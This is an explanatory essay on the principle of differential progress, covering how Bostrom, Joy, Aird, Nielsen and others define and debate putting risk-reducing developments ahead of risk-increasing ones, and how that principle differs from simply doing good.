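# Differential progress: putting risk-reducing developments ahead of risk-increasing ones, and how this differs from doing good

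## Where the idea came from and what it was meant to solve

Differential progress is the principle that people should favour developments that lower the risk of a global catastrophe over developments that raise it. A "development" here is any fairly lasting change in technology, knowledge, institutions or values, good or bad. The principle began as a narrower proposal about the order in which technologies arrive.

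Suppose the world is going to get both a laboratory technique that lets a small team build a new and deadly virus and a vaccine that works against that virus. If the vaccine comes first, the world can already protect itself when the technique appears. If the vaccine comes ten years after the technique, the world ends up with the same two inventions, but for those ten years one accident or one malicious group could start a pandemic that nobody knows how to stop. As an illustration, if the chance of a release were 1% each year, the chance of at least one release before the vaccine arrived would be nearly 10%, or about 5% if researchers halved the wait.

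*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that introduced the idea, describes a case from around the turn of the century that came uncomfortably close to the bad order. Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus for pest control instead made a form of mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not affect humans, but some suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier, and the researchers soon published their work openly.

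The philosopher Nick Bostrom was mainly concerned with risks worse than an epidemic. He sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. He reserved the term existential risk for threats to all of humanity from which it could not recover, either because it would go extinct or because it would permanently lose most of its potential. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if the species survived. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers any risk of harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A world war with conventional weapons would be a catastrophe, and Bostrom added that calling such a thing "endurable" does not make it acceptable.

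The distinction matters because societies got better at managing epidemics, earthquakes and car crashes by going through many of them, and they can't learn to prevent extinction that way. The protection has to be in place beforehand. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He gave no time frame and offered this as a subjective opinion, so it should be treated as one. His argument about the order of technologies does not depend on the figure.

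### Joy's answer: give the technologies up

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, had already raised the worry publicly in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in *Wired* magazine. He focused on genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and individuals. Unlike a bomb, which goes off only once, the machines or organisms they produced could also copy themselves.

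Joy considered building defences and rejected the idea. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed an "active shield" against runaway nanomachines, which would work like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, much as an immune system can attack the body. He thought defences against the other technologies would have similar problems, because they would come too late and developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop.

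That left what he called relinquishment, which means limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had a precedent in the United States, which had abandoned the development of biological weapons unilaterally and without conditions, reasoning that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to copy. International conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed.

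Joy acknowledged that relinquishment would be hard to enforce. Unlike biological weapons, which were a military matter, his three technologies had obvious commercial uses, and companies were developing nearly all of them. An inspector could not easily tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Enforcement would require verification on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. A reply published the next month, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dismissed his thoughts on relinquishment as unrealistic.

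### Bostrom's answer: change the order

Bostrom, who was at Yale when his paper appeared in March 2002, had discussed these matters with Joy and shared much of the diagnosis. He too thought it much easier to build a destructive nanobot than an effective defence against one. If everyone carries on as before, the danger is therefore likely to arrive before the protection, and he expected a "period of vulnerability" in between.

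He doubted the remedy, arguing that if a technology is feasible and promises large profits, it is probably impossible to prevent someone from developing it. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies don't require rare materials or large factories that inspectors could find. Even if most countries agreed not to develop a technology, a few unscrupulous ones could continue. Those holdouts might also demand so much in return for joining a treaty that the others could not satisfy them all, even if the treaty would leave every country better off.

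Bostrom noted that a ban is sometimes good enough even if people occasionally break it. A few violations of a ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, for example, do limited damage. But a single violation could be terminal if the banned technology is a machine that feeds on organic matter and copies itself in the wild. He concluded that governments could not rely on a ban for technologies of that kind.

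He then argued that people who cannot stop an invention can still control how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. How much control they have, he noted, depends on who "we" are. He therefore thought policy should work on speed and order, an approach he named differential technological development and defined as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". Among beneficial technologies, he gave special weight to those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

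For nanotechnology, the order he wanted was defensive systems in place before many independent powers could acquire offensive ones. The word "many" is doing work there: a secret held by one or two governments may stay put for a while, but once it is widely shared, further spread is extremely hard to prevent. For biotechnology he had a shopping list for the fast lane: vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics. In the slow lane he put biological warfare agents and the means of delivering them. Developments that help attack and defence equally he counted as neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them and so gained a lead over its enemies. Even the neutral ones might help against natural hazards. (He also wanted superintelligence early, a judgement that has aged less comfortably than the one about vaccines.)

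Even if governments cannot enforce a ban on a terminal technology, they may be able to slow it down. This is much easier, because a ban has to hold everywhere and forever, while a delay only has to last until the defence is ready. Bostrom's principle therefore still involves restriction, but with a more achievable aim. He had worked through such a case just before he introduced the principle. He imagined that a leading laboratory has built an assembler, a machine that can make a large range of objects to atomic precision, and that dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than a defence. He called for strict temporary limits on how anyone may use assemblers, with thorough monitoring, until countermeasures are in place. If a country refused to join, he was prepared to contemplate force.

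Bostrom didn't think stopping technology altogether was safe either. A humanity that never developed advanced technology would lose most of its potential, which is an existential disaster by his definition. Joy had not asked for such a halt, but this is why Bostrom looked for a policy that lets development continue.

### Does everything possible get invented in the end?

This idea rests on an intuition that technological development is inevitable, which Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, later made explicit as the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compared the space of such capabilities to a large box, and research to pouring sand into it. Where people pour the sand determines where it piles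 up first, but the whole box eventually fills if they keep pouring. A neglected capability is still developed eventually, either by an indirect route or because general advances have made it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom pointed out two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people could never reach it, however hard they tried. Or people might be able to develop the only technology that provides a capability but never do so, even while research continues elsewhere.

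The case for differential technological development requires only that nobody can reliably block the particular dangerous technology at issue for good. It doesn't depend on whether humanity also gains every other possible capability. Someone who thinks a certain weapon could stay uninvented forever can count never building it as an option and still care about the order in which other technologies are developed. The 2002 argument rested on a more modest and more political claim, about profits and weak enforcement, and it appeared years before the conjecture.

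If the conjecture is true, though, choosing what to research affects which capabilities humanity has in the meantime, but not which ones it eventually has. The order still matters because a civilisation can be destroyed before it acquires them all. Bostrom accordingly listed the order of development among the things that may affect the outcome, along with laws, culture, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance. He also noted that having a capability does not mean using it.

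But the argument also needs two things that the conjecture cannot establish. The first is that a workable defence exists. The conjecture covers only what is possible, and some dangers may have no good defence to speed up. This is the main disagreement between Joy and Bostrom. If Joy was right about shields, developing them sooner gains nothing, and the only options left are delay or abstention. The second is that funders can speed up one technology without speeding up another by the same amount, for example the vaccine without the virus. Bostrom said that directing research money one way rather than another might bring some capabilities sooner. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much sooner, and what else would come with them.

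The conjecture also has no timeline, so it is compatible with a restriction that delays a dangerous technology for two hundred years. Anyone living during that delay would call the restriction a success.

### The house lock

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a similar complaint about the original passage, which he finds "overly dismissive" of bans as a partial solution. He writes that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar, but he still benefits from having them. He thinks bans, though similarly imperfect, belong among the tools of differential technological development.

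Nielsen's example is nuclear power. Opponents did not stop it as a whole, but he thinks it plausible that they stopped or greatly delayed certain types of nuclear technology that had large commercial potential. They did this mostly by making development so expensive that companies left much of the field unexplored, rather than through an outright legal ban. Nielsen argues that public sentiment and other outside pressures can radically change a technology's commercial potential, which is his answer to the objection that technologies this expensive never had large commercial potential. He takes no position on whether the outcome was good for humanity.

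The point about commercial potential is the more damaging part of the objection, because Bostrom takes profitability as given in his first premise. If campaigners, insurers or regulators can make a technology unprofitable, fewer inventions are unstoppable than Bostrom supposed.

The comparison with a lock is less certain. A burglary causes a limited loss, so a lock that prevents nine out of ten is well worth having. Bostrom had already accepted that partial prevention is worthwhile for ozone-destroying chemicals. He was worried about cases where a single failure ends everything, and a leaky ban cannot be the whole plan there. But it can still give people more time to work on a defence. On this reading, Nielsen's objection is compatible with the principle but corrects the list of tools, because a leaky ban is one way to "retard" a dangerous technology.

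### From technologies to ideas, institutions and values

Bostrom's own passage had already gone beyond technology. It ended by recommending peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper, which he considered beneficial in almost any scenario. He qualified this in a footnote, writing that a million dollars could transform the amount of research on existential risk but would make little difference to world peace.

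Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made the wider version explicit. They called it differential intellectual progress, which applies Bostrom's priority to knowledge and ideas and treats technology as a special case. They were writing about the possibility that human-level AI would lead fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity, and about how to improve the odds that people keep such a process under control. The wider version suits that subject because an insight into how to control a machine is useful well before anyone has a device to deploy.

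Brian Tomasik used the same term in 2013 and argued that people with different values could gain from it. He wanted philosophical sophistication, a more cosmopolitan outlook and institutions for cooperation to advance ahead of powerful tools. In 2014 Paul Christiano examined a related question, the long-run value of faster technological, economic and social progress across the board. When Bostrom restated his principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he still applied it only to technology but now mentioned existential risk by name.

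Michael Aird gave the idea its broadest form in 2020. He used "differential progress" to mean prioritising developments of any kind that reduce risk over those that increase it. A treaty on laboratory inspections, or a lasting change in how much voters care about future generations, can therefore count in the same way as a vaccine.

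## What the principle says and what it leaves open

People often use the names of these versions interchangeably. In a 2020 post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Aird tried to distinguish them. He proposed three definitions, with each broader one including everything the narrower ones cover.

### Technology, ideas, anything

The narrowest version of the principle is Bostrom's differential technological development, which would favour a vaccine against an engineered virus. But Bostrom wanted to speed up "beneficial" technologies in general, so his wording, taken literally, would also favour a better dental anaesthetic, which does not reduce the risk of a catastrophe. He kept the word "beneficial" when he restated the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

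Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, extended the principle from technology to intellectual progress and narrowed its contrast to effects on risk. They defined differential intellectual progress as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". This excludes the anaesthetic, which neither reduces nor increases risk in their sense, but includes some philosophy. They thought that a good outcome from a rapid leap in machine intelligence would depend partly on solving certain problems in decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose) and value theory (the study of what is worth wanting) before anyone creates the first such AI. Bostrom's version does not cover solutions to those problems, at least as he first used the word "technology", because they would be ideas rather than devices.

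Aird's definition of differential progress is the widest: "prioritizing risk-reducing developments over risk-increasing developments". He took the definition of differential intellectual progress, deleted "intellectual" in both places and replaced "progress" with "developments". Other writers had already used the shorter term, but he found none who explained whether they meant something different by it or were just abbreviating. His example of what the wider definition adds is the spread of democracy to a place where people already know what democracy is but don't have it. He does not claim that democracy lowers risk. His examples are meant to illustrate the concept, and he lists economic growth both among the developments that might reduce risk and among those that might increase it.

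The wide version can also compare technology as a whole with other kinds of progress, which the narrow version can't do because it only ranks technologies against one another. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik suggested that speeding up technology as a whole may do more harm than good, with plenty of exceptions, and that advancing social science is probably good. Aird thinks the essay is about differential progress, despite its title, because much of what it discusses isn't intellectual.

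### When is a development "intellectual"?

That last judgement assumes that people can tell intellectual developments from other kinds, but one reader of Aird's post could not. Everything on Aird's list of non-intellectual developments looked intellectual to this reader, who suggested in the comments that a development might count as intellectual whenever somebody involved gains relevant knowledge. But the reader could not think of a case in which nobody learns anything relevant, so this test would make the two wider concepts the same. The reader also tried counting work as intellectual if even perfectly rational agents would need it before they changed the world, and as non-intellectual if it is needed only to get actual humans to act. That would have made most of behavioural economics non-intellectual, which seemed wrong to the reader.

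Aird replied that a development is intellectual only if someone had to learn something for the effect to occur. Learning that merely happens along the way doesn't count, even if it is inevitable.

Suppose a speaker wants a country to become democratic and explains to an audience how democracy works. If the audience then supports democracy because of what it has learned, the effect passed through knowledge and the case is intellectual. Now suppose the speaker explains nothing but gives a stirring speech that makes democracy look attractive. The listeners probably still learn something, such as that the speaker is impressive, but this is a side effect, since the speech worked directly on their emotions. This case belongs only to the widest concept. Aird adds a variant in which a listener decides to support democracy after working out that doing so will win the approval of friends. This case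 is intellectual again, because the listener needed that knowledge to reach the decision. The test for technology is similar, in that a change in technology has to be a necessary step between the action and the effect.

The reader accepted this, and it does solve the problem they had raised. It also means that the label depends on the route rather than the result, since the same country can become democratic by either route. Aird conceded that the test isn't perfectly precise. Founding a democracy involves working out where to draw constituencies and whether to have a president or a parliament, and he was happy to classify such work either way.

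Two other cases are harder. A good speech usually teaches and inspires at once, and some listeners would have been persuaded by either the knowledge or the inspiration alone. The knowledge helped persuade these listeners, even though it was not strictly necessary.

The other case is a factory that makes another hundred million doses of an existing vaccine. Bostrom's definition of technological development seems to include it, since the definition covers the "implementation" of technologies. But the extra doses protect people without anyone having to learn anything. If the factory counts as technological, some technological developments are not intellectual, and the categories no longer nest. Aird can keep the nesting by counting only new inventions as changes in technology, but then the factory belongs only to the widest category. This matters little in practice. A funder who wants to lower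 the risk of a pandemic should compare the factory with a research grant whatever either one is called, and the widest definition is the most convenient because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the factory is technological.

### The word "progress"

The term "differential progress" is awkward because "progress" usually implies improvement, so "risk-increasing progress" sounds like a contradiction. Aird uses the word for relatively lasting changes that could be good or bad. His examples of changes that might raise risk include nationalism and egoism, which few people would call progress.

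A commenter objected that slowing something dangerous should not count as progress. Aird called this a fair point. He would have preferred the term "differential development", but he kept the established names to avoid confusion and used "developments" in his definitions. He also noticed that he had made the problem worse by extending the idea to things like nationalism, since the risk-increasing work Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind was research on more capable AI, which many people would call progress.

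The objection is partly about vocabulary, but it has some substance. Slowing a development changes when it happens, but is not itself a development in the way that a vaccine is. The principle therefore has to cover the whole mix of developments and their timing, and a person can improve that mix by adding to it or by holding part of it back. Bostrom would ideally like uranium enrichment to regress, becoming harder and more expensive than it is today.

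In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) avoided the word "progress" in naming the principle. When they announced the paper, they wrote that they had considered the names "differential progress" and "responsible innovation sequencing", but chose a term close to Bostrom's because it fitted best with the academic literature on responsible innovation. They saw merit in covering more than devices, and thought one could do this either by extending the concept beyond technology or by defining technology broadly.

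Bostrom has broadened what he counts as technology. In 2009 he wrote that it includes "not only gadgets but also methods, techniques and institution design principles". Ten years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he also included "ideologies, concepts, and memes". His restated principle therefore covers far more than it would have in 2002. *Differential progress*, an entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do good effectively), concludes that on this usage his concept is roughly equivalent to the widest one.

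Bostrom's broad sense of "technology" covers templates and procedures that people can use to get things done. The design of a parliament is one, but a population becoming calmer or less nationalistic is not obviously one.

The broad sense also weakens Bostrom's premise that nobody can reliably stop a profitable technology. The premise is plausible for a drug or a chip but much less so for a constitution, which earns nobody a profit and which a country can adopt and later lose. People who apply the principle to institutions and values can still accept its advice, but they need a different argument for it.

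### What "prioritise" could mean

The other important word in the definition is "prioritising", which is more ambiguous than "progress". Bostrom describes the aim in several ways within a few lines of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wants dangerous technologies to advance more slowly relative to protective ones. He also wants the protective ones to arrive first or, if that isn't possible, "that the gap be minimized", meaning the time between the two arrivals.

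These aims are related but different. Suppose a dangerous technique is five years away and the defence against it is fifteen. If researchers double the speed of work on the defence, it arrives after seven and a half years. The relative rate has improved, and the gap has shrunk from ten years to two and a half, but the dangerous technique still arrives first.

A similar problem arises when people compare amounts of danger and protection instead of dates. A funder who resolves to prioritise protection could be aiming for protection to grow faster than danger, for the gap between the two to shrink, or for total risk to fall. (The separation of these three readings and the numbers below are original analysis, and none of the authors named here should be held to them.)

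Suppose laboratories know how to make ten viruses that could cause a pandemic, and vaccines exist for four of them. A decade later, laboratories know how to make fourteen, and vaccines exist for seven. The number of viruses has grown by 40% and the number of vaccines by 75%, so the ratio of vaccines to viruses has risen from 0.4 to 0.5. But the number of viruses without a vaccine has also risen, from six to seven. Whether protection has grown faster than danger depends on whether we compare percentages or absolute numbers, because there are four more viruses but only three more vaccines.

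Whether total risk has gone up depends on how a release would happen. If each virus without a vaccine has its own 1% chance of escaping every year, perhaps because a separate team works on each one, the yearly chance that at least one escapes rises from about 6% to about 7%. If the world instead has a fixed number of accidents, each involving a virus drawn at random from the list, the share that no vaccine can stop falls from 60% to 50%. A malicious group that can choose freely will pick a virus without a vaccine in either decade, so neither the ratio nor the gap affects that threat much.

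A shrinking gap doesn't guarantee safety either. If a larger vaccine programme had covered nine of the fourteen viruses, five would lack a vaccine instead of the original six, and both the ratio and the gap would have improved. But if laboratory techniques had meanwhile become so cheap that each of those five had a 2% yearly chance of release, the yearly chance of at least one release would be nearly 10%, and the world would be in more danger than before.

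The ratio can also worsen while the gap improves. If laboratories lose the ability to make two of the original ten viruses and a manufacturer stops making one of the four vaccines, the ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.375, but the gap narrows from six to five.

| | Viruses | Vaccines | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Both grow | 14 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Larger vaccine programme | 14 | 9 | 0.64 | 5 |
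| Both shrink | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 5 |

"Protection" could reasonably be defined to include everything that makes a release less likely or less harmful, with each virus weighted by the danger it poses. The gap would then equal the total risk, and the last two readings would agree by definition. However, while funders can count vaccines and viruses, they would have to estimate the risk before they could measure protection in this wider sense, and the count was meant to help them make that estimate.

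Aird writes that differential progress "always results in a net reduction in risks". Only the third reading, on which total risk falls, can support that claim, and the claim also needs a baseline. Suppose that without the funder, the four new viruses would still have appeared and there would still be only four vaccines. The funder has then reduced the number of viruses without a vaccine from the ten there would have been to seven. If each virus is equally likely to escape, the world is more dangerous than it was a decade ago but less dangerous than it would have been without the funder. Aird's claim makes sense only if he is comparing the world with what would otherwise have happened, since it would be strange to deny that someone reduced risk because other people increased it.

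Even so, the claim is close to true by definition, because an action that failed to reduce total risk would not qualify. Aird's actual wording is looser. A funder who spends 90% of a budget on vaccines and 10% on making viruses easier to build has, in the ordinary sense, prioritised the risk-reducing work, but the 10% might do more damage than the rest prevents.

"Net" also requires counting all the relevant risks together. Sandbrink and colleagues aim only to reduce "a specific risk across a technology portfolio". A measure that did this but raised another risk by more would count as a success for them and a failure on Aird's test.

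The principle also leaves open which risks count. Tomasik would replace "risk" with "suffering" in Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition, which can reverse the judgment about whether a project should be put first. Most people who worry about extinction would see shelters that let civilisation recover from a near-extinction as clearly protective. Tomasik probably opposes them because they make it more likely that humanity will colonise space, which he expects to greatly increase the amount of suffering. He and a shelter builder could therefore both favour "differential progress" and fund opposite things.

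### An action or an outcome

The published definitions differ on whether a failed attempt counts as differential progress. Suppose a foundation pays for a vaccine that doesn't work. Bostrom's definition begins with "trying", so the attempt is enough. Muehlhauser and Salamon chose "prioritizing", which Aird kept. That word describes how people allocate effort, so the foundation meets their definition too. But *Differential progress* has "the hastening of risk-reducing progress and the delaying of risk-increasing progress", and the foundation doesn't meet this definition because it hasn't hastened any progress.

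Conversely, a company that prioritises only sales might produce the outcome the principle recommends. If it sells air filters, for example, it might slow the spread of airborne disease in every building that uses them.

Aird mostly uses the term for a principle or an action, but says in a footnote that he would be happy to use it for an outcome as well. The difference matters for his claim that differential progress "always results" in a net reduction in risk. An outcome can include a reduction in risk, but an action can only make one likely. Aird also says that differential progress has positive effects "in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. That wording suits an action, and a careful version of his claim would use it instead of "always results".

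People have also started to use the term in a third way, calling a technology itself "DTD", short for differential technological development. Nielsen notes that using the term as a noun treats it as a fixed property that some technologies have and others lack. This helps funders sort applications, but the original idea was comparative. Whether money for a particular vaccine improves the mix depends on what the same money would otherwise have done and on what else is about to arrive, not just on the vaccine itself.

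### Rule, heuristic or lens

The principle also leaves open how strictly someone who accepts it must follow it. One possibility is that reducing risk always comes first. Nielsen considered this while trying to describe a liberal society that "strongly prioritizes" differential technological development and keeps its liberal values. He admitted that "strongly" does not settle how strong the priority should be, and he considered replacing it with "absolutely". He thought an absolute priority should in principle leave room for a lot of experimentation, but he suspected that in practice it would lead to a culture that puts safety first to its own long-run detriment.

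Tomasik offers his advice about technology and social science as a "general heuristic", a rule of thumb with many exceptions. He compares it to saying that one group is better than another at something on average, even though the two groups overlap a great deal. He thinks such generalisations are useful for broad questions, such as whether a country should spend more on engineering programmes. But someone choosing a career would learn far more from examining the particular job than from labelling it "technology" or "social science". Effective Altruism Concepts' *Differential Progress* similarly describes the idea as an "informal framework" for choosing what to work on.

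Sandbrink and colleagues seem to have become more cautious over time. In the abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) in Oxford's research archive, they propose "a responsible innovation principle". In the abstract of the version they revised in December 2023, they call the principle a "consideration" and the approach "one lens" that may help people think of options for governing a technology. They add that it doesn't replace broader responsible governance of innovation, and that any options it helps identify should then be assessed more holistically. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, is about as modest in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*. He begins with the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who tried to make aggressive war impractical by teaching threatened cities how to defend themselves. He calls the approach a strategy with limits and costs, and says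 it may not be a cure-all for dangerous technologies, just as lessons in siege defence were unlikely to abolish war.

Even if it is only a lens, the principle can change which options people consider. Aird gives the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In his view, the public argument is almost entirely about whether a given line of research does more good than harm, even slightly. People who have the principle in mind would also ask whether they could put more resources into reducing the risk. They might then find a better use for the money, even if the original research does more good than harm.

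The lens reading fits the evidence best, mainly because the stricter readings require more than the definitions can supply. A rule to put risk reduction first needs a settled measure of risk and a settled baseline, and the virus example shows how easily two sensible measures can give different answers. Someone looking for options can tolerate that, since they only need the principle to suggest a vaccine programme or a delay that they would otherwise have overlooked. They still have to decide whether the option's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

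## Good actions that are not differential progress

Towards the end of his post, Aird distinguishes putting risk-reducing developments ahead of risk-increasing ones from putting good things ahead of bad ones. An action can do a lot of good without making a catastrophe any less likely, and an action that makes a catastrophe less likely can have downsides that outweigh its benefits. He thinks the two categories overlap heavily, but an action can still be both good and risk-reducing, only one of the two, or neither.

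| | Good on balance | Not good on balance |
|---|---|---|
| **Differential progress** | Developing a vaccine against a virus that laboratories will soon be able to make | Holding back a technology that carries a minute risk and would greatly improve people's lives |
| **Not differential progress** | Handing out mosquito nets | Swindling pensioners out of their savings |

The bottom row includes both actions that raise risk and actions that don't change it. Publishing instructions for a deadly virus belongs there, along with the swindle. An action can raise risk slightly and still be good if its benefits outweigh the added risk.

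People often conflate differential progress with doing good. Chris Leong, responding online to the slogan "Progress is real, desirable, and possible", wrote that we want differential progress, which he described as speeding up the technologies most likely to be beneficial and slowing those most likely to be harmful. A mosquito net qualifies under that wording because it is beneficial, just as a better anaesthetic qualifies under Bostrom's. This is a reasonable goal, but a funder who adopts it to prevent catastrophes could spend the whole budget on excellent projects that don't prevent any.

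### Mosquito nets

Aird gives the example of distributing bed nets, which he says plausibly does good by improving the health and wellbeing of people alive now, rather than by changing the risks humanity faces.

The good they do is unusually well documented. GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, describes a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation in *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*. The money will pay for 92 million insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. GiveWell thinks that 46 million of them would not reach anyone without the grant, and it estimates that the nets will avert roughly 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death averted. Over its whole history, GiveWell has directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention, which it estimates will save more than 235,000 lives, at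 about $4,300 each.

According to GiveWell, malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, about 11% of them in the Congo. The grant should therefore avert about as many deaths as malaria causes there in a year. This benefit doesn't depend on whether humanity goes extinct in 2100 or on any theory about extinction.

People who talk about catastrophic risk generally mean an event that may or may not happen, such as a nuclear war. Malaria already kills 600,000 people every year, and health workers can try something, count the deaths and try something better. Because these deaths are spread over many countries, they could count as harm on a global scale, which is how catastrophic risk is usually defined, and anything that reduces malaria would then reduce a catastrophe. But if the definition covered every large and steady cause of death, it would include most of public health, and the principle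 would no longer give a funder much guidance.

Nets would probably not qualify even then, because they wear out after a few years and have to be replaced. A cheap vaccine that ended malaria would be a lasting change, unlike another round of nets.

Aird leaves open whether nets affect catastrophic risk. Saving children and relieving poverty may change how a society develops, with consequences for risk that are hard to trace. He argues that someone can have a sufficient reason to pay for nets without knowing those consequences.

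### One night in 1983

Other good actions do reduce the risk of a catastrophe, sometimes enormously, but leave no lasting change. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because five missiles seemed too few for a real first strike and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

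Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack. His superiors might have waited for confirmation from ground radar, which would have shown nothing. But relations between the two countries were very bad that autumn, and his decision probably lowered the chance of a nuclear war.

It still doesn't count as differential progress in Aird's sense, which requires a relatively lasting change. The next morning the Soviet Union had the same missiles, satellites and procedures for responding to an alarm, so the next officer to see a false alarm would face the same choice and might choose differently.

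According to accounts of the incident, engineers later corrected the fault by checking the satellites' reports against those of a satellite in another orbit. Their work counts as differential progress because it was a lasting improvement in a protective technology, but it may have done less to prevent a war than Petrov did.

Suppose, for illustration, that reporting an attack that night would have carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, and that false alarms create a 1% chance in each later year. By dismissing the alarm, Petrov removes ten percentage points of risk in a few minutes. If the engineers then halve the yearly chance to 0.5%, their work takes about 24 years to reduce the total chance of war by the same amount. It would take less time if the alarm had been less dangerous, but the lasting change is not necessarily the more valuable one.

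Petrov's decision had a lasting effect if civilisation is still here because of it, but the definition covers only changes in the world's technology, knowledge, institutions or values. This restriction makes sense for a principle meant to guide research budgets and policy, because a government can't arrange for a particular officer to show good judgement on a particular night. It can make lasting changes, such as training officers to distrust a lone warning or requiring a second source before anyone reports an attack.

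The word "relatively" leaves the boundary vague. A two-year moratorium on a dangerous technique is temporary, but it may allow a vaccine to arrive first. That would change the order of lasting developments, which is what Bostrom wanted from delays. A guard who turns an intruder away from a laboratory does good but probably doesn't change that order.

### Developments that help both sides

Developments that help attack and defence equally, which Bostrom called neutral, can also do good without being differential progress. A faster way of growing cells in a laboratory might be neutral if it speeds up work on vaccines and biological weapons to the same degree. It might still be well worth having if it also makes ordinary medicines cheaper.

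Speeding up dangerous and protective work "equally" can mean bringing both forward by the same number of years or cutting the time left for both by the same proportion. Suppose a technique for making a deadly virus is ten years away and the vaccine against it is twenty, which leaves an exposure window of ten years between them. If a new method brings both forward by three years, they arrive in seven and seventeen years, and the window is still ten years. If the method instead halves the remaining time for both, they arrive in five and ten years, and the window shrinks to five years.

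Someone who cares about the length of the window would call the method neutral in the first case and protective in the second. It is unclear from Bostrom's wording which comparison he meant.

Bostrom's exception for natural hazards is broader than it looks. A laboratory method that helps human attackers and defenders equally also helps doctors against a virus that jumps from bats to people, and it does not make that virus more dangerous. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic natural pandemic is 2% and the chance of an engineered one is 1%. If the method cuts the natural risk to 1.5% without changing the engineered risk, the total falls from about 3% to about 2.5%. The method is neutral for security, as Bostrom said, but it counts as differential progress on Aird's test, which is a net reduction in risk.

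A method that makes natural pandemics rarer could greatly reduce catastrophic risk, since these pandemics have killed tens of millions of people. It would probably reduce existential risk much less, because humanity has survived every natural pandemic so far. Christiano argued in 2014 that almost all the problems that could permanently change human affairs are of our own making. If he is right, a neutral development does little for humanity's long-term survival, and the main reason to pursue it is that it improves lives in the meantime.

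### Surviving and flourishing

Humanity could also survive but make little of its future. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, is about preventing this. In the opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) contrasts two ways to improve the future. He describes the prevailing approach as trying to avoid futures with roughly zero value, for example by reducing the risk of extinction. His alternative is to make good futures even better.

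The argument rests on a simple model, which MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, set out in more detail. They approximate the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities:

Expected value = S × F

S, for "Surviving", is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. F, for "Flourishing", is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it.

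Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of survival (S) is 90% and the value of the future if humanity survives (F) is 30% of the best it could achieve. The expected value is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 30%, a gain of three percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the chance of survival at 90%, would raise it to 90%, a gain of 63 points.

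This shows how much there is to gain, but not how much of it people could achieve by working on the problem. MacAskill claims only that work on flourishing is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. He thinks flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem, but probably harder to make progress on.

The researcher Carl Shulman saw a problem with estimating the stakes in this way. A future might have very little of its possible value because that value is the product of many factors, and most of them go badly. There is then a lot of room for improvement, but fixing one factor leaves all the others unfixed. For example, if ten independent factors each halve the value of the future, about 0.1% of the possible value remains. Fixing one of them doubles that to about 0.2%. Doubling the value of the future would be an extraordinary achievement, and proportionally far more than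 raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. But it gains only about 0.1% of the possible value, not the 99.9% that seemed available, so a funder who used the larger figure would badly overestimate what one project can do.

One example of work on flourishing, from the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, is helping future people reach correct moral views about digital beings, meaning possible minds that run on computers. If such beings can suffer and people treat them as tools, the future could be very bad for them even if civilisation is perfectly secure. Improving those views would be a good and lasting change in values, but it doesn't seem to reduce risks such as war or a pandemic.

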